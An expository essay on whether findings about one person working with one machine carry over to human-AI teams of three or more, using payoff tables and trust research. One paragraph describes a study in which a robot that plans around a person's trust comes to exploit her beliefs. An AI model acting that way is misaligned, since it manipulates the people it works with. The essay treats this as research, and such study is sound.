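# Two-agent models of coordination, cooperation and trust, and their limits for human-AI teams of three or more

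## Dyads, coordination, cooperation and trust

A dyad is a pair of agents, human or machine, whose actions affect each other. Much of the research on how people work with automation concerns dyads, such as one operator with one automatic controller, or one player with one program in a game. Many of the teams that engineers now want to equip with AI have more than two members, so engineers must decide how far findings about dyads apply to larger teams.

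A mountain rescue service, for example, might use two people and two AI systems to look for two hikers after a flood. A coordinator at the base runs the search, and a pilot flies the helicopter. The search system uses drone images to rank the places where the hikers might be, and the route system turns that ranking into flight plans that allow for fuel and weather. These four agents form six pairs: the two people, the two systems, and four pairs of a person and a system.

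The service could learn a good deal about those four mixed pairings from a study of one person with one system. Researchers could have the coordinator use the search system and count how often she accepts a wrong ranking. They could also measure how many good rankings she needs to see after a bad one before she stops checking by hand, and whether she checks less when the screen shows the images the ranking is based on.

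Now suppose the pilot has never used the search system. The coordinator mentions over the radio that the system sent a crew up the wrong gully last month, and from then on he discounts every flight plan that starts from one of its rankings. An experiment with only the pilot and the search system would not produce this distrust, because it came from a third party. The coordinator also counts one piece of evidence twice. She takes the route system's plan as confirmation of the search system's ranking, but the route system used that ranking as its input. She could make this mistake even if she dealt sensibly with each system separately.

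### The terms

Two people carrying a wardrobe down a staircase are a dyad. If a friend at the bottom calls out directions, the three form a triad, which consists of three agents and the effect each has on the relation between the other two. In this case, the friend changes how the carriers coordinate, because they now listen to the friend instead of watching each other.

The unit of analysis is what a study measures and draws conclusions about. A study of furniture movers could measure how much each carrier lifts, how fast a pair gets down the stairs, or how many flats the whole crew empties in a day. These measures may not agree, because two strong carriers can still make a slow pair.

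Coordination means managing the timing and arrangement of actions that depend on one another. The carriers coordinate when they step together and turn on the landing at the same time. They want the same thing and only have to make their steps fit. Cooperation means giving up some individual benefit for a shared goal when the two conflict. A carrier cooperates by taking the lower end, which is heavier, when each would rather the other took it. In the rescue, keeping the drone and the helicopter out of the same gully is coordination, and a pilot cooperates by giving up his rest period for one more flight.

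The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts a definition of a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one AI system that must work together to complete a task. A driver with a navigation app that changes the route as traffic builds up is close to the smallest case. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments in the field, also counts teams of one or more humans and agents. Yet the National Academies committee also describes teaming as a step beyond one human with one machine. It acknowledges that two members can technically form a team, but adds that the literature on teams mostly concerns three or more. Because the term is used so loosely, researchers can present a study of one person and one program as research on human-AI teaming, and a reader who relies on the label may apply the result to a team of five.

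*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The individual who decides whether to trust is the trustor, and the agent, which can be a person or a machine, is the trustee. The carrier who walks backwards meets both conditions, because he cannot see the stairs and will fall if his partner fails to warn him. If he could see every step, or if a fall could not hurt him, he would have little need to trust his partner.

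The National Academies committee holds that in coordination, where goals already agree, trust mostly benefits the relationship, by creating goodwill that makes later work easier. In cooperation, where goals conflict, trust directly affects the decision at hand. The committee's example is the "strain test", in which helping a teammate means giving up time or other resources. When someone helps anyway, the teammate's trust in them tends to grow. A task in which helping requires no sacrifice contains no strain test, so an experimenter studying cooperation has to build a conflict between goals into the task.

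### Trust as reliance and trust as a relation

Lee and See wrote about people relying on machines at the wrong times. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See wanted trust to match what the machine can do, which they call calibration. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse.

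They distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they described a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

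Many later researchers measured behaviour and treated it as trust. The National Academies committee observes that studies of system performance often define trust as relying on a machine or complying with its signals, and it counts this as one of two obstacles to progress on trust in human-AI teams. The other is the lack of research on the organisation around the machine, including how people negotiate and change their goals. The committee accepts that reliance may be a sensible measure for a system with a narrow, well-defined job, but objects that it misses trust as a process that develops over many encounters and affects whether agents cooperate.

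Lee and See model trust as a feedback loop. People who distrust an automatic controller leave it switched off, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has no chance to grow. Two operators who start with slightly different attitudes can therefore end up behaving very differently, one running the plant automatically and the other by hand. In work by Lee and Moray that Lee and See review, an equation that lets trust change gradually after each fault accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

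The loop lacks a second party with something at stake. Lee and See point out that trust between people often grows out of repeated decisions in which each side is aware of the other's behaviour and intentions, and that someone may act reliably in order to get a good response. They saw no such symmetry between people and machines. Their best evidence is an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some participants knew that they were handing it to an automatic controller. Others believed that they were handing it to another operator, although the same controller did the work. Participants in the second group were more likely to hand over control if they thought that others saw them as untrustworthy. In the first group, how participants thought others saw them made no difference. One possible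 explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

A pump controller behaves the same way whoever is using it. The National Academies committee emphasises systems that adapt to their users, and it uses the term responsivity for how effectively a machine adapts to the person and the situation. Suppose the coordinator rejects two rankings in a row and the search system begins to display the images behind each one. Her next decision then depends on how the system responded to her earlier ones, and a single accuracy figure no longer describes what she is dealing with. This is closer to trust between people, although the machine need not have intentions or care about its reputation.

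### The committee's model and its limits

The Air Force Research Laboratory asked for the report because it was unsure that existing research could support the design of future systems. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, appointed eleven experts and gave them nine months from May 2021. The experts reviewed the literature and held a two-day workshop, but ran no experiments. Their description of AI software as brittle and weak at natural language reflects the software of that time. Their findings about pairs concern the number of agents, so better software does not by itself make them obsolete.

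In Chapter 7, the National Academies committee models trust with a diagram taken from Chiou and Lee's 2021 relational account. In the diagram, one human agent and one automated agent meet repeatedly in a "goal environment", and trust develops from the outcomes. The committee calls the dyad "a simple unit of analysis" for exploring how coordination and cooperation are related. It chose the dyad because using two agents makes explicit the structural influences on trust that studies of larger groups usually leave implicit.

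"Structural" here refers to the choices open to each agent and to how the outcomes depend on both agents' choices. The coordinator can follow a ranking or check it by hand, and the search system can return a quick analysis or a thorough one. That makes four combinations, few enough to write down and compare. She needs trust if checking takes an hour and the water is rising, but not if it takes a minute and the helicopter is still refuelling. An analyst can therefore identify the need for trust from the situation before considering her personality or the design of the screen. *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* uses similar reasoning to identify the one-on-one interactions that require trust.

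The National Academies committee acknowledges that its model does not cover trust in groups of three or more, or how distrust might spread by reputation through a network of agents. These are large omissions, because the same chapter lists as a consistent finding, from Lee and See onwards, that trust in a machine affects and is affected by other people who might use it. This includes passive users, who do not operate the technology but whose dealings with others pass through it. The committee also cites a recent meta-analysis that found reputation to be an influential source of trust in AI. It suspects that distrust is more than low trust, and that someone who thinks a system has been hacked is in a different frame of mind from someone who merely finds it inaccurate. If so, a rumour of sabotage and a rumour of poor accuracy may affect the people who hear them differently.

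Lee and See had already found a small case of such influence. People respond more slowly to a warning after false alarms, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the slowing. Lee and See also noted that nobody had yet studied how trust develops when several people share responsibility for automation. Each person has to judge both the machine and the colleagues who might take over from it. They also describe meta trust, their term for one person's trust that another person's trust in the machine is appropriate. The coordinator needs meta trust before she leaves the pilot alone with the route system.

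Eighteen years later the National Academies committee recommended research on much the same gap. Its Research Objective 7-6, "Trust Evolution in Multi-Echelon Networks", begins from the claim that trust in such networks, where an echelon is a level of command, has "unique properties that cannot be captured by studying dyadic trust alone". The committee considers studies of pairs critical for understanding how trust changes through interaction and how it affects coordination and cooperation, but of limited use for understanding how trust spreads or how it affects the performance of a whole organisation. It therefore asks for studies of teams of three to eight, teams of teams, and networks. It also wants research on people at the edge of a team's work who affect the outcome, and on how coalitions form across teams, a coalition being a subset of agents who act together, possibly at the expense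 of the rest. As a team grows from three members to eight, the number of pairs rises from three to 28 and the number of triads from one to 56.

The objective is a request for research, and the committee offers little support for it. The works it cites include two 2010 papers, one by Moreland and one by Williams, that disagree about whether a pair is a group. The claim could mean that researchers have so far measured too little outside the pair or, more strongly, that no amount of data about separate pairs would be enough. The pilot's distrust shows the difference. One can describe it as a chain of pairs: the coordinator's experience with the search system, what she tells the pilot, and how he treats the flight plans. But researchers would still need to find out how much weight he gives her word against what he sees for himself, which an experiment with only him and the system cannot measure.

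The report's reasoning tends to support the stronger reading. Quandt's review, also titled *Human-AI Teaming*, highlights the report's observation that a team is not reducible to the sum of its members, since good individual performance does not guarantee good team performance. That is a reason to study the pair instead of the single operator. It may equally be a reason to study larger teams, although the observation alone cannot show how much a third agent changes or in which kinds of work. The evidence has to show what pairs reveal about coordination, cooperation and trust, and what researchers miss if they study only pairs.

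## Why researchers study pairs, and whether a pair is a group

When a researcher studies one person working with one machine, there are few possible causes for a change in the person's behavior. If the coordinator in the mountain rescue starts checking every ranking by hand, either the search system prompted it or she changed her mind for her own reasons. If the pilot is also in the room, his reaction is another possible cause, because she may have started checking when she saw him frown.

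A machine partner also gives the researcher more control than a human one. An experimenter can program the search system to get 80% of its rankings right and to make its first mistake on the twelfth, so every participant works with the same partner. Two human participants react to each other, so each pair soon has its own history. The experimenter could hire an actor to play one of them, but the actor will get tired and warm to some participants more than others.

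Studying pairs also requires fewer participants. Members of a team influence one another, so a researcher usually has to treat the whole team as one observation. Comparing two screen designs, with 40 teams using each, takes 80 people if a team is one person and one machine, and 240 if it is three people and one machine.

Researchers also seldom give one person two machines, even though each team would still need only one participant. The difficulty is that a second machine multiplies the number of conditions. One system that is either accurate or inaccurate gives two conditions, and two such systems give four. Varying whether the second system uses the first one's output doubles that to eight, and at 40 people per condition the study needs 320.

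The National Research Council's *Collective Behavior* (2015), a summary of discussions between researchers from several sciences, includes the argument that research should start with pairs because going from one member to two changes far more than adding a member to a group of 20, and because processes that matter in larger groups are likely to be easier to see in a pair. The team that discussed the question was less confident. After comparing protein pairs, animal parents and merging companies, its members found nothing that all pairs share except having two members. They agreed that pairs can divide up tasks, but were unsure whether a pair alone can show collective behaviour, by which they meant a new function that none of the individuals has.

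### How often people meet in twos

Researchers might also study pairs because people spend so much of their time in them. In *The prevalence of dyads in social life*, Peperkoorn, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested whether people do, using four surveys and a diary study with 4,398 participants in all. Two surveys, one Dutch and one American, asked how many people were present the last time participants went to dinner, saw a film, chatted or worked on a project. A third asked Americans what group size they would prefer for such activities in future, and a fourth asked participants about activities with people of their own sex. The diary study prompted 274 Dutch participants by smartphone seven times a day for a week to report the last situation they had shared with anyone since the previous prompt.

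Of the 7,200 social situations in the diaries, 52.6% involved two people, 18% three and 9.1% four. In the surveys, the pair was the most common size for almost everything except restaurant dinners. These are shares of people's experiences. Pairs make up an even larger share of gatherings, because three people could report a gathering of three but only two could report a pair. Correcting for this raises the ratio of pairs to triads in the diaries from about 3:1 to over 4:1.

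Pairs had a much smaller lead in the activity closest to teamwork. When Americans gave their preferred group size for a future project, 29.6% chose two people, 25.9% three and 25.5% four. The diaries cannot show whether people meet in pairs as often at work as at leisure, because Peperkoorn and colleagues did not record what participants were doing.

They also asked whether pairs are more common than the ease of organising small groups would explain. They assumed that ease of coordination alone would make the number of members beyond two follow a Poisson distribution, a standard curve for counts. For almost every activity, a model that allowed for more pairs than this distribution predicts fitted better. They concluded that something besides ease of coordination favours pairs, but this depends on the Poisson assumption, which they did not test. Couples probably account for some of the excess,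 since situations with a romantic partner more often involved only two people than other situations did.

The researchers proposed four explanations, also untested, and not all of them carry over to a person with a machine:

- **Reciprocity.** In a pair, someone who withholds help in return for a selfish act hits only the person responsible, whereas in a triad the innocent third member suffers as well. A search system that adapts to its user could take part in an exchange of this kind, but a fixed one cannot respond to reward or punishment.
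- **Coordination.** A person in a pair has only one partner to watch and understand. This applies to machines as well, since one screen is easier to follow than two.
- **Exclusion.** Neither member of a pair can shut out the other without ending up alone. A coordinator who closes the search system gives up a tool, and she may be glad to.
- **Reproduction.** Courtship and the care of infants mostly happen in twos, which has no bearing on a rescue.

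The frequency of human pairs is therefore a weak argument for studying human-machine pairs. A better argument is Peperkoorn and colleagues' suggestion that large joint efforts may break down into pairs, as when one person holds a spike and another swings the hammer. In the rescue, the coordinator and the search system might form one pair that produces a ranking, and the pilot and the route system another that plans a flight. But the first pair passes its ranking to the second, along with any mistakes in it.

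### Simmel on the third member

*The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), by the German sociologist Georg Simmel, is the classic account of how a third member changes a pair. A pair ends when one person leaves, while a group of three may continue. Each member of a pair therefore deals with the other person and has no sense of a group that would outlast them both. A pair also has no majority to overrule one of its members. Neither member can leave an unpleasant duty to "the group" or do something in its name that they would be ashamed to do in their own.

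Simmel allowed exceptions. A husband and wife may feel they owe something to the marriage itself, and two business partners have duties to the firm much as they would to a third party. So even on his account, whether people form a group does not depend only on how many of them there are.

Simmel thought that the step from two to three matters more than any later one. He describes a household with a single servant, who tends to identify with the employer because there is no one else to identify with. Two servants can unite against the employer, but the employer can also use their jealousy of each other to keep both obedient. Simmel argued from cases like this, drawn from family life and political history, and measured nothing, so his claim about the third member is best treated as a hypothesis.

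A third member can also take on roles that do not exist in a pair. Suppose the coordinator and the pilot disagree about where to fly. A duty officer could mediate by passing on each one's reasons without the anger, which Simmel thought helped prepare the two sides for peace. A second pilot could profit from the quarrel by offering to fly the coordinator's route and taking over the job. Someone who wanted more power in the service could start the quarrel to control them both. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* gives the two selfish roles Latin names, *tertius gaudens* for the third member who profits and *divide et impera* for the one who divides.

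A machine can fill some of these roles without having an interest in the outcome. The route system in effect mediates between the coordinator and the pilot if it displays the fuel cost of both routes side by side, and it can divide them by showing them different maps. Profiting from a quarrel does require an interest in the outcome, so the company that sells the system fits that role better than the system does.

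Simmel's test of what happens when a member leaves is harder to apply. If the coordinator switches off the search system, she is alone, as he would expect. But she can switch it on again an hour later, and whether she gets the same partner back depends on what the system has stored. If it kept her corrections, the work resumes where it stopped, but if it lost them, it has no record of her, though she remembers their dealings. The manufacturer may also have replaced the software under the same name in the meantime, and her experience of the old version could then mislead her. The service can also run a copy at another base, so the system can "leave" one coordinator while working with another, or never leave anyone.

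Only the part of Simmel's argument about dependence still applies, and in this case the dependence is lopsided. Either of two human partners can leave, and because both know this, each has leverage over the other. The coordinator can end her dealings with the search system by closing a window, but the system cannot threaten to leave. She may still depend on it heavily, and if it crashes in the middle of the search, she loses her partner just as she would if a colleague went home. An experimenter studying how a departure affects a human-AI pair would have to specify who can end the arrangement and how much survives a restart.

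Simmel's point about responsibility may fail too. A coordinator can say that the system chose the gully, and nobody in the helicopter has ever met the company behind it. That looks like the impersonal body that Simmel thought a pair lacks. But one explanation of the pasteurisation experiment that Lee and See reviewed was that people keep all the responsibility when their partner is a machine. Some people may shift responsibility to the system while others keep it, and the same person may respond differently before and after an accident.

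### Moreland against Williams

More than a century after Simmel, two social psychologists argued over whether pairs belong in research on groups. Moreland (2010), in *Are Dyads Really Groups?*, argued that they do not, for four reasons. Pairs form and dissolve more quickly than groups. People feel stronger, and often different, emotions in them. Pairs are also simpler, so some group phenomena cannot occur in them and others may work differently. Finally, most researchers who study pairs do not study groups, and they use different theories and methods and publish in different places. Kipling Williams replied the same year that most group processes operate in pairs. He granted that coalitions cannot form in pairs, because they require someone to be left out.

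Both sides accept that a pair lacks something, but they disagree about how much it lacks and whether that is enough to withhold the word "group". Definitions will not settle this. For example, Peperkoorn and colleagues use an older definition of a group as two or more people who influence each other, which makes every dyad a group from the start. A distinction in Lisa Slattery Walker's encyclopedia entry on small groups is more useful. She separates research on small groups, which often means sets of people who meet face to face, from research on group processes such as status and justice, which operate in groups of any size. Researchers who study these processes therefore have little reason to exclude pairs.

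Some of Moreland's reasons hold up better than others when one member is a machine. His point that pairs are short-lived is doubtful even for people, since many marriages outlast many committees. With a machine, it is hard to say what to measure, because a session may last two minutes while the same person opens the program every day for years. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, ran into this problem when they tried to classify experiments by how long the team existed. Many papers did not specify this, so the two researchers instead recorded whether the task would be a one-off or part of a longer arrangement outside the laboratory.

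The argument from emotion can apply at least to the human member. The coordinator may feel angrier with the search system when she is alone with it than when she can joke about it with the pilot. Researchers could test this by giving the same system to people alone and in pairs. A difference would be worth knowing about, but it would be one of degree, and Williams could accept it without giving up his position.

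The separation between the literatures on dyads and groups is a fact about researchers, and it would disappear if they read one another's work. In research on human-AI teams, it largely has. Hughes and Habli found the same label applied to experiments with one person and an image classifier and to a simulation in which four people and one AI diagnosed patients. They doubt that findings transfer freely between such different teams. Moreland's warning about the problems of mistaking dyads for groups seems to apply here.

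His strongest argument is the one from simplicity, which applies to machines as well as people because it depends only on the number of members. One person and one system cannot divide into a majority and a minority, and neither can learn about the other from a third teammate. Some roboticists take a similar view. *Robots in Groups and Teams* (2020), a literature review, describes the move from one person with one robot to a group as a fundamental change in complexity that current theory does not capture.

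Williams could answer that these are a few exceptions to a long list of shared processes, but the length of the list matters less than which process is at work in a given case. If the question is how quickly someone learns that a system is right four times out of five, Williams seems correct, and a study of pairs should provide most of the answer. The pilot in the rescue, however, distrusted the search system because of something the coordinator said. An experimenter can imitate this in a pair by telling the participant beforehand that the system once sent a crew up the wrong gully. But this replaces the coordinator with a line in the instructions, so the participant cannot ask her how she knows, and she cannot change her mind after the next flight.

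### How much of the research concerns pairs

The share of research that goes beyond pairs depends heavily on what counts as a third member. Schneiders, Cheon and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Dyadic Interaction*, reviewed all 587 full papers from the leading conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2020, and classed 164 of them, or 28%, as non-dyadic. The share rose from 8% in 2008 to 36% in 2020. The reviewers counted any physically separate digital device as a further party so long as one of the devices was a robot, so one person with a robot and a tablet qualified. In 85 of the 164 papers, a single person dealt with several devices. Only 79 papers, about 13% of the 587, had more than one person in the interaction. The 423 papers not classed as non-dyadic were not all studies of pairs, because they included papers that the reviewers had removed for using only simulated robots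 or having no users.

Stricter criteria give a far smaller number. *Social Group Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) screened 4,482 papers and kept 44, or about 1%. It included only work on the computational challenges of social interaction with groups, so this percentage does not show how rare research on groups is.

The most useful count for human-AI teams comes from Hughes and Habli, who searched for papers up to April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team" and found 53 with experiments they could analyse. Thirty-four used one person and one AI, seven used two people with one AI, six used one person with two AIs, and six used larger groups of people with one AI. Some papers included more than one arrangement, and pairs made up 59% of the 58 arrangements. The search would have missed work published under other names, such as human-autonomy teaming, so the true proportion could be somewhat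 different.

The same review found no experiment with both several people and several AIs, so none resembled the rescue team, with its two people and two systems. The tasks were also narrow. In 18 studies the person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision, and no study had people and AI negotiate from opposing positions. Such experiments can reveal a good deal about coordination but probably less about cooperation.

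Other reviewers left team size out of their summaries. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of human-AI teaming published between 2015 and 2025. Its summary table gives each study's year, country, article type, topic and field of application, but not how many people and machines took part. A reader who wanted to know whether a result about trust came from a pair or a team of five would have to go back to the original paper.

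Even a study with several people in the room may rest on a model of pairs. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 studies of proactive robots, which start an interaction or offer help without waiting for a command, in settings with at least two people. In 38 of them (60.3%), the robot treated each person as a separate target, using that person's gaze, distance or speech to decide what to do and ignoring how the people were related to one another. In 29 studies, the robot took account of some property of the group, such as who was looking at whom or how much each person had spoken. Four studies fell into both categories. The reviewers developed these categories as they read, so the exact figures depend on their judgement.

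Treating people as separate targets was most common when the robot had to approach or join people who were already together. Of the 24 papers with this task, 22 had the robot single out individuals. Tanjim and colleagues contrast this with a study in which Fischer and colleagues sent a robot towards people sitting together. The people glanced at one another and decided among themselves whether to respond before they turned to the robot. A robot designed around one person at a time may classify such a glance as a loss of interest and move on. Its designers would not find this mistake by testing it with one person, because that person would have nobody to glance at.

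## Theory of two agents: how a situation creates the need for trust

When two agents have two choices each, a table of four cells can describe the whole situation. Each cell holds a payoff for each agent, a number for how good that outcome is for them. Researchers call what the table records the situation structure. The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut built interdependence theory on such tables. The theory sorts social situations by how much each party controls its own outcomes and how much it controls the other's.

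### Two tables

Suppose the coordinator and the pilot in the mountain rescue lose radio contact, and each has to pick one of two channels to try again. They can talk only if they pick the same one, and neither channel is better than the other. The first number in each cell is the coordinator's payoff and the second is the pilot's.

| | Pilot picks channel 1 | Pilot picks channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
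| Coordinator picks channel 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Coordinator picks channel 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The two agents may fail to find each other, but any outcome that is good for one is equally good for the other. If they agreed on a channel before take-off, neither has a reason to break the agreement.

Now suppose the service runs two bases, and a person schedules the crews at one while a program schedules them at the other. Because the bases are busy on different days, a spare crew would complete only one search a week at home but three at the other base. Each scheduler can lend its spare crew or keep it, and each aims to complete as many searches as possible at its own base. In each cell, the number for the person's base comes first.

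| | Program lends | Program keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Person lends | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Person keeps | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the program does, the person's base completes one more search if she keeps her crew: four instead of three, or one instead of none. The same is true of the program's base. But if both keep their crews, the bases complete two searches in total instead of the possible six. Game theorists call a table like this a prisoner's dilemma. Chiou (2016), in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, compares the same two kinds of table to distinguish coordination from cooperation. She places the need for trust in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides do badly unless each can count on the other not to defect (here, to keep its crew).

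Trust alone would not be enough, however. Even if the person is certain that the program will lend, her base still does better if she keeps her crew. Trust can change her decision only if she cares about something besides her own base's total. Kelley and Thibaut allowed for this by separating the payoffs a situation offers from the payoffs people act on after thinking about it. They called the change from the first to the second a transformation.

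The need for trust depends on the transformation. If the person counts searches at both bases, lending gives her six instead of four when the program lends, and four instead of two when it keeps, so she lends either way and does not need to trust the program. If she wants neither base to do better than the other, she should lend when the program lends and keep when it keeps. As in the radio problem, the right choice then depends on what she expects the other side to do. Trust therefore matters most to someone who is willing to help as long as the other side helps too. The program's designers carry out its transformation when they decide what it should maximise.

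### When a table is a trust game

In the usual trust game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, one side moves first. The trustor decides whether to trust, and the trustee then honours or betrays that trust. Below, A stands for the trustor's payoffs and B for the trustee's. The first digit is 1 if the trustor trusts and 2 if not, and the second is 1 if the trustee is trustworthy and 2 if not. *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) lists four conditions that game theorists usually set. For example, the trustor could be a traveller who asks a stranger, the trustee, to watch her suitcase.

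| Condition | Payoffs | The suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A12 is lower than A21 and A22 | If the stranger takes it, she is worse off than if she had kept it with her |
| Improvement | A11 is higher than A21 and A22 | If it is safe, she is better off than if she had dragged it along |
| Temptation | B12 is higher than B11 | The stranger would gain by taking it |
| Mutual gain | B11 is higher than B21 and B22 | The stranger would rather help and be thanked than not be asked |

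The crew table does not meet the improvement condition, because the person does best when she keeps her crew and the program lends. The traveller has no such reason to hold back, because asking the stranger is her best choice if she is sure he is honest.

When all four conditions hold and the two will never meet again, game theory predicts that a selfish stranger would take the suitcase, and that the traveller, foreseeing this, never asks. Game theorists find this solution, called the subgame perfect equilibrium, by reasoning from the last move back to the first. People trust each other much more often than it predicts, which researchers have explained by reputation, guilt, kindness and a sense of what one ought to do.

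Temptation is the condition that fits machines worst, because a machine such as a gearbox gains nothing by breaking. Razin and Feigh note that research on trust in robots seldom considers what the trustee would get by acting differently, and they give the example of a self-driving car. If the owner trusts the car and it drives safely, the car's side gains 30. If it fails, that side loses 50, because the owner may stop using it and the maker's reputation suffers. These payoffs can belong to the car, the manufacturer or the insurer, none of which gains from a failure. The owner still needs to trust the car because it may fail anyway. She is worried about its ability, whereas the traveller is worried about the stranger's motives. Razin and Feigh therefore require only exposure and improvement in their analysis.

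Designers can bring back something like temptation through the objective they give a machine. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) models a game in which the robot has information about both players' objectives and the person knows only her own. She learns about the robot's objective by watching it act. If she is trusting, she assumes that it acts as though she already knew its objective, so she does not suspect it of acting to influence her beliefs. A robot that plans around her trust can end up taking advantage of her. This can happen without anyone programming the robot to deceive, as long as its objective differs from hers and her beliefs affect how well it does.

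### Own control, partner control and joint control

Exposure and improvement show whether a situation calls for trust, but not how much depends on each side. For that, Razin and Feigh use interdependence theory to split the trustor's payoffs into three parts. They give the owner of the self-driving car the following payoffs:

| | Car works | Car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Owner uses automatic mode | 50 | −100 |
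| Owner drives manually | −50 | 30 |

She is reasonably happy after a safe automatic trip, and a failure during one is a catastrophe. The −50 represents an accident while she is driving that she thinks the car would have avoided, so it includes her regret. The 30 represents her satisfaction when she drives herself and later hears that the automatic mode did not work.

Own control is the difference that her choice makes on average, giving equal weight to the car working and failing:

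½ × [(A11 + A12) − (A21 + A22)] = ½ × [(50 − 100) − (−50 + 30)] = −15

Partner control is the average difference that the car makes by working instead of failing, with equal weight on her two choices:

½ × [(A11 + A21) − (A12 + A22)] = ½ × [(50 − 50) − (−100 + 30)] = 35

Joint control is the average difference between a good match and a bad one. In a good match, she trusts a car that works or drives when it would have failed:

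½ × [(A11 + A22) − (A12 + A21)] = ½ × [(50 + 30) − (−100 − 50)] = 115

The effect of her choice alone slightly favours driving. But that effect (−15) is small compared with the 115 that depends on whether her choice matches what the car does, so she mainly needs to know whether the car will work.

The same formulas give very different results for the first two tables. In the radio table, own control and partner control are both zero and joint control is 3, so each side can help or harm the other only through whether their choices match. For the person in the crew table, own control over lending is −1, partner control is 3 and joint control is zero. Lending reduces her base's total by one search whatever the program does, and receiving the program's crew adds three searches whatever she does. Because matching brings no gain, a forecast of the program's behaviour does not help a selfish scheduler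 choose.

A forecast of whether the car will work helps its owner decide whether to use automatic mode. If the car works with probability p, automatic mode is worth 50p − 100(1 − p) to her on average, and driving is worth −50p + 30(1 − p). The two are equal when 230p = 130, or p is about 0.57. She should use automatic mode if p is higher than that and drive if it is lower. In terms of control, the threshold is one half minus the ratio of own control to twice joint control, which here is 0.5 + 15/230.

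Partner control does not appear in this formula. Suppose a failure also brings a repair bill of 50, whether or not she was using the automatic mode. Both payoffs in the right-hand column fall by 50, and partner control rises from 35 to 85, but the threshold stays at 0.57. Her payoff now depends more on whether the car fails, but she has no more reason to use or avoid the automatic mode. Someone can depend heavily on a machine in this sense without it being any harder to decide whether to trust it.

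Better alternatives do change the decision. Interdependence theory includes a "comparison level for alternatives", roughly how good a person's other options are. If a train home makes not using automatic mode worth 20 more in both columns, own control falls from −15 to −35, and automatic mode becomes the better choice only when the car's probability of working is above about 0.65. In this model, an owner with other ways to get home needs the car to be more reliable before using automatic mode than an owner without them.

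The figure of 0.57 depends on payoffs that Razin and Feigh invented for illustration. Their table omits the most ordinary outcome, in which the car would have worked but the owner drives herself and arrives safely. If that outcome replaces the accident and is worth 20 to her, the threshold rises to about 0.81. If the loss from a failure is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 0.99 even with the other payoffs in the original table unchanged. The formulas show which payoffs matter to the decision, but not how large those payoffs are.

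### Situations that make trust unnecessary

Exposure and improvement both hold exactly when partner control and joint control are each larger than the absolute value of own control. As Razin and Feigh put it, a trustor who can accomplish the goal alone has no need for trust.

For example, suppose the coordinator gets a payoff of 50 for following a correct ranking from the search system and −100 for following a wrong one. If she checks by hand, she always finds the right answer, so her payoff is the same whether the ranking is correct or wrong and depends only on how long the check takes. An hour's delay while the water rises reduces the payoff to −40, and a minute's delay reduces it to 49. If the helicopter is still refuelling, she loses nothing by checking and gets the full 50.

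| Time lost by checking | Payoff for checking | Own control | Partner control | Joint control | Accuracy at which following pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | −40 | 15 | 75 | 75 | above 40% |
| A minute | 49 | −74 | 75 | 75 | above 99.3% |
| None | 50 | −75 | 75 | 75 | never |

Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and she knows it. She should follow it when checking would take an hour and check when it would take a minute, although her opinion of the system is the same in both cases. If checking took no time, the improvement condition would fail, because even a perfect system could only equal what she can do herself. A researcher who recorded how often she followed the rankings, but not how long the checks took, could easily conclude that her trust had changed.

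### The relational model

A table describes one decision, but people usually deal with a machine many times. Erin Chiou and John Lee's 2021 relational model, which the National Academies committee adopted, places that decision within a longer process. The model has four parts: the decision situation, semiotics, the interaction sequence and strategy.

The decision situation is the table itself. Semiotics concerns the signs through which each side learns about the other, such as a forecast on the screen or an explanation of a ranking. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) identifies semiotics with the older information-processing view of trust, in which the main problem is getting the right information to the operator. How informative a sign is depends on the situation. In the radio example, the message "channel 2" settles which channel to use. In the crew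 example, the message "I will lend" is weak evidence, because a scheduler that plans to keep its crew has just as much reason to send it.

The interaction sequence is a series of decisions in which the outcome of each affects the next. Suppose the program lends every week until the person keeps her crew, and then never lends again. Let d be the chance, each week, that another week will follow. If she always lends, her base can expect a total of 3/(1 − d) searches. If she keeps her crew from the start, her base completes four searches in the first week and one in each later week, for an expected total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Lending is at least as good when d is one third or more. So even a scheduler who cares only about her own base has a reason to lend if the two are likely enough to meet again.

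Strategy is how an agent acts across the sequence. Never lending again is a harsh strategy, since one lost message could end the arrangement permanently. A program that returned to lending once the person did would recover from such mistakes. Chiou's dissertation cites work by Axelrod and Hamilton in which starting cooperatively did better in the long run than starting uncooperatively. The National Academies committee suggests that a good strategy could help an AI teammate maintain cooperation where competition would otherwise be likely.

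The calculation also shows why a dependable program may not be enough to get the person to lend her crew. If the program lends every week no matter what she does, her base gets four searches a week when she keeps her crew and three when she lends it, so a selfish person has no reason to lend. Future weeks can affect her choice only if the program's lending depends on what she does.

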